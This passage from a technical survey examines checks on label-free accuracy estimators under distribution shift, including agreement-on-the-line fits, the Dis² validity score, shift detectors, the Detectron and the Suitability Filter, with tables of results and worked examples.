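| CIFAR-10.2 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 8.23 |
| Satellite images | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.89 |

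The warning was correct on both Camelyon17 and iWildCam. ALine-D's error was about 5 points on each, compared with an average of 1.5 points on the eight shifts where agreement followed a line.

A user cannot tell from a low R² what went wrong. On Camelyon17, the accuracy and agreement lines had nearly the same slope (0.37 and 0.38), but the models were scattered widely around both. On iWildCam, the slopes themselves differed (0.70 and 0.41).

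The user also can't tell from it which estimator to use instead. Switching to ATC would have more than doubled the error on both domains. But with fine-tuned foundation models, ATC was more accurate on 11 of the 12 shifts with a poor fit.

### Good fits with wrong estimates

R² measures how closely agreement follows a line, but the estimate is right only if accuracy follows the same line. Suppose the agreement line has a slope of 0.84 and an intercept of −0.22, while the accuracy line has the same slope but an intercept of −0.6. For a model with 90% source accuracy, the agreement line predicts about 80% accuracy on the target, but the actual accuracy is about 68%. This error can occur even when both lines fit perfectly. Lee and colleagues proved that the intercepts can differ in this way in their simplified networks.

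This also happens with real models. CIFAR-10.2 passes the check easily, yet ALine-D's error there was only a point smaller than on iWildCam. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* reports larger errors, even though it excluded every shift with an R² of 0.95 or below. On the four domains of OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs, ALine-D was off by 13% to 18% of the true accuracy. At a true accuracy of 70%, an 18% error is more than 12 points. ATC did worse on all four, so passing the check was a sign that ALine-D was the better method, but not that its estimate was accurate.

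The choice of models can also produce a misleading fit. When the fine-tuned copies of CLIP differed only in the order or selection of their training data, their agreement still followed a clear line, but the resulting estimates were far off. The line was close to the diagonal, which normally means that the shift has done little harm. A user could retrain the copies with random heads to see whether the line moves, but the study warns against relying on agreement alone.

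### The Dis² validity score

Rosenfeld and Garg propose a different check for their error bound, which depends on a critic trained to disagree with the model on the target. The check is to watch the critic's training. Giving the critic fewer features tightens the bound, but with too few the critic misses real disagreements and the bound falls below the true error. When they reduced the features to their main directions of variation, they noticed that training changed at around the point where the bounds began to fail. The critic quickly learned to agree with the model on the source when it had all the features, but with very few its agreement rose slowly and sometimes fell back.

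Their validity score summarizes this pattern. Let a_i be the critic's agreement with the model on the source after training epoch i (one pass through the data), and let m be the epoch with the highest agreement. Then

score = a_m / (a_1 + Σ |a_i − a_(i−1)|), summing from i = 2 to m

If agreement rises steadily to 90%, the changes add up to 90% and the score is 1. If it goes from 60% to 80%, back to 70% and then to 90%, the score is 90/(60 + 20 + 10 + 20) = 0.82. A slow but steady rise also scores 1, so the formula penalizes only reversals, although slow training was part of what Rosenfeld and Garg had noticed.

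The score was roughly linearly related to the gap between the bound and the true error. Keeping only bounds with high scores gave tighter results, but the bounds were valid somewhat less often. Rosenfeld and Garg say the score is far from perfect and was the first measure they tried. Choosing a minimum score also requires labeled data from other domains.

The score can suggest that the critic has too few features, but it cannot show whether the critic differs from the model's answers at least as much as the true labels do. Testing that assumption requires target labels. Among shifts with at least 500 target examples, Rosenfeld and Garg could confirm it almost with certainty for 55.7% when the critic used all the features and for 25.7% when it used the logits. The other cases remained undecided.

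### Detecting a change in the data

Other checks look for a shift without estimating accuracy. Saeed and colleagues tested several on simulated streams of 200 source inputs followed by 200 inputs from a changed domain. Two of them keep a running total of unusual values. One tracks the model's highest probability, and the other tracks the distance between the model's internal representation of each input and its representations of source inputs. A third counts how often the model gives each answer over the last 50 inputs and uses a χ² test to compare those proportions with the usual ones.

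The table gives the share of streams in which each detector raised an alarm, first for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and then for the 4-billion-parameter one.

| Type of change | Highest probability | Distance from source inputs | Predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New domain | 98%, 97% | 97%, 98% | 97%, 94% |
| Requests that may fit no option | 98%, 94% | 98%, 98% | 94%, 98% |
| Class proportions | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 95%, 99% |
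| Altered option lists | 34%, 8% | 1%, 0% | 70%, 64% |
| No change (false alarms) | 2%, 5% | 6%, 5% | 6%, 10% |

When only the class proportions change, each input still looks like a source input and the model stays as confident as before. The test on predicted labels detected the change after about 36 inputs, but its false alarm rate exceeded the 5% that Saeed and colleagues had aimed for.

The old cutoff can still meet the risk target after an alarm. After the class proportions changed, the selective risk at the old cutoff averaged between 5.4% and 8.6%, within the 10% target. In the earlier example with urgent messages, the same kind of change raised the selective risk from 10% to 50%. The alarm would look similar in both cases. With enough data, a detector can also pick up a change too small to matter.

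A check can also miss a harmful change. When Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option in a test, the distance measure marked none of the questions as unfamiliar because their text had not changed.

Even a correct alarm doesn't provide a new cutoff. Saeed and colleagues switched to a stricter cutoff after each alarm, but 84% of the larger model's streams of MMLU exam questions still exceeded the 10% target. For the smaller model, on requests that might not fit any option, 20% of streams exceeded the target without the switch and 38% did with it.

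### Tests aimed at harmful shifts

A test can instead look for changes that are likely to affect the model's answers. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced the Detectron, an early test of this kind and a forerunner of the Dis² critic. The Detectron trains up to five new classifiers of the same type as the model, each to perform well on the source while disagreeing with the model on as many target inputs as possible. Training is weighted so that one more correct answer on the source counts more than disagreement on the entire target sample.

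The procedure then repeats the training with fresh source inputs in place of the target sample. If disagreement is much easier to learn on the target sample than on the source inputs, the source data do not determine the correct answers on the target, and the model may be wrong there.

The Detectron works with very few inputs. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate for a version that compares how uncertain the combined classifiers are.

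| Target domain | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs | Best other method, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| Heart disease records, other health systems | 45% | 88% | 100% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 35% | 56% | 92% | 33% |

Accuracy fell on all three targets, so the alarms were justified. But the 5% false-alarm rate applies to samples with no shift, so these results do not show how often the test would flag a harmless shift. Ginsberg and colleagues state that covariate shift is the only kind of shift a test can identify without labels.

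Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, ask whether accuracy has fallen by more than a margin m that the user chooses. Their filter works in three steps:

1. Train a logistic regression on labeled source examples to predict whether each answer is right, using 12 signals such as the highest probability and the gap between the top two scores.
2. Average the predicted chances of being right on a second labeled source set (μ_S) and on the unlabeled target (μ_T).
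3. Use a one-sided t-test to decide whether the data rule out μ_T < μ_S − m. If they do, output "suitable". Otherwise, output "inconclusive".

The filter treats the model as unsuitable until the data show otherwise, so a small sample tends to give an inconclusive result rather than false reassurance.

On satellite images, with a margin of zero, the filter passed none of the about 8,400 tests in which a model's accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. There were nearly 29,000 tests in total, but they reused 46 target sets and three trained models, so they amount to far fewer independent trials. Across satellite images, cell images and online comments, the filter wrongly passed at most 3.1% of the unsuitable cases on average.

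The filter was also tested on favorable domains. Baek and colleagues had found average errors below 3 points for both ATC and average confidence on the satellite and cell images, and the online comments in this test came from the source distribution. The tests did not include Camelyon17 or iWildCam, where confidence estimates had done much worse.

The filter is itself a confidence estimator with a significance test added. The test allows for random variation in the sample, but not for a correctness predictor that is too optimistic on the target. If δ_S and δ_T are the amounts by which the predictor overestimates accuracy on the two domains, the margin should be

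m′ = m + δ_S − δ_T

Suppose the user allows a drop of 5 points, and the predictor's accuracy estimate is correct on the source but 10 points too high on the target. The corrected margin is then −5 points, so the predicted accuracy would have to be 5 points higher on the target than on the source for the check to pass. Pouget and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the false-positive rate without knowing the predictor's errors on the source and target, and they propose measuring them with a small labeled target sample. Their experiments used the uncorrected margin.

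A correct result from the filter may still not justify the cutoff. In the example with urgent messages, overall accuracy did not change, so a filter with a positive margin, perfect accuracy estimates and enough data would have passed the model.

### Comparing several estimators

A user can also run several estimators and treat a wide spread between them as a warning. If two estimates differ by 16 points, as ATC and average confidence did in the first worked example, at least one of them is wrong by 8 points or more, whatever the shift. Close estimates can still all be wrong in the same direction.

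Baek and colleagues' results suggest that the spread between estimates is informative. The average errors imply that the ATC and ALine-D estimates differed on average by at least 6.5 points on Camelyon17 and 7.2 on iWildCam, but by at most 3.3 points on seven of the eight shifts with a good linear fit. On the eighth, CIFAR-10.2, the average difference could be anywhere from 0.4 to 8.3 points. These results cover only ten domains, and the spread for any one model could be quite different from these averages.

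Comparing estimators works best when they rely on different assumptions. On the two-class radar recordings, average confidence, difference of confidences and ATC all failed, but comparing ATC with optimal transport would have revealed an average gap of at least 23 points.

The spread between estimates does not show which one to believe. Optimal transport was much closer to the truth on the radar data, but average confidence was much closer in the example with urgent messages. Always taking the lowest estimate is safer, but the system may then withhold many right answers, and it does not help when every estimate is too high.

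### Failures that pass every check

The earlier example, in which 60 answers go out of date while the questions stay the same, would pass all of these checks even though the selective risk rises from 5% to 15%. If the user's other models are no newer, every pair of models agrees as often as before, so the points lie on the diagonal with an R² of 1. The mix of answers and the distances from source inputs do not change. It is no easier for a new classifier to disagree with the model than it was on the source, and there is no difference between the domains for the Dis² critic to use. Every accuracy estimator gives the source accuracy, so the estimates have no unusual spread. With a positive margin and enough questions, the suitability filter passes the model, and more unlabeled questions only make that result more certain.

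Random errors in the target labels would have the same effect if the errors are unrelated to the inputs. Questions with false premises could also pass the checks if they resemble ordinary questions and all the models answer as if the premises were true.

Checks without labels may catch a broken shortcut. If the model uses only the shortcut, its scores and answers may look normal, but a new classifier trained on the full inputs could use the reliable feature to disagree with it. A critic limited to the model's own features could not do this if those features leave out the reliable one. If these checks can't settle whether the estimate is wrong, the user can label a small random sample of the target answers above the cutoff and count the errors.
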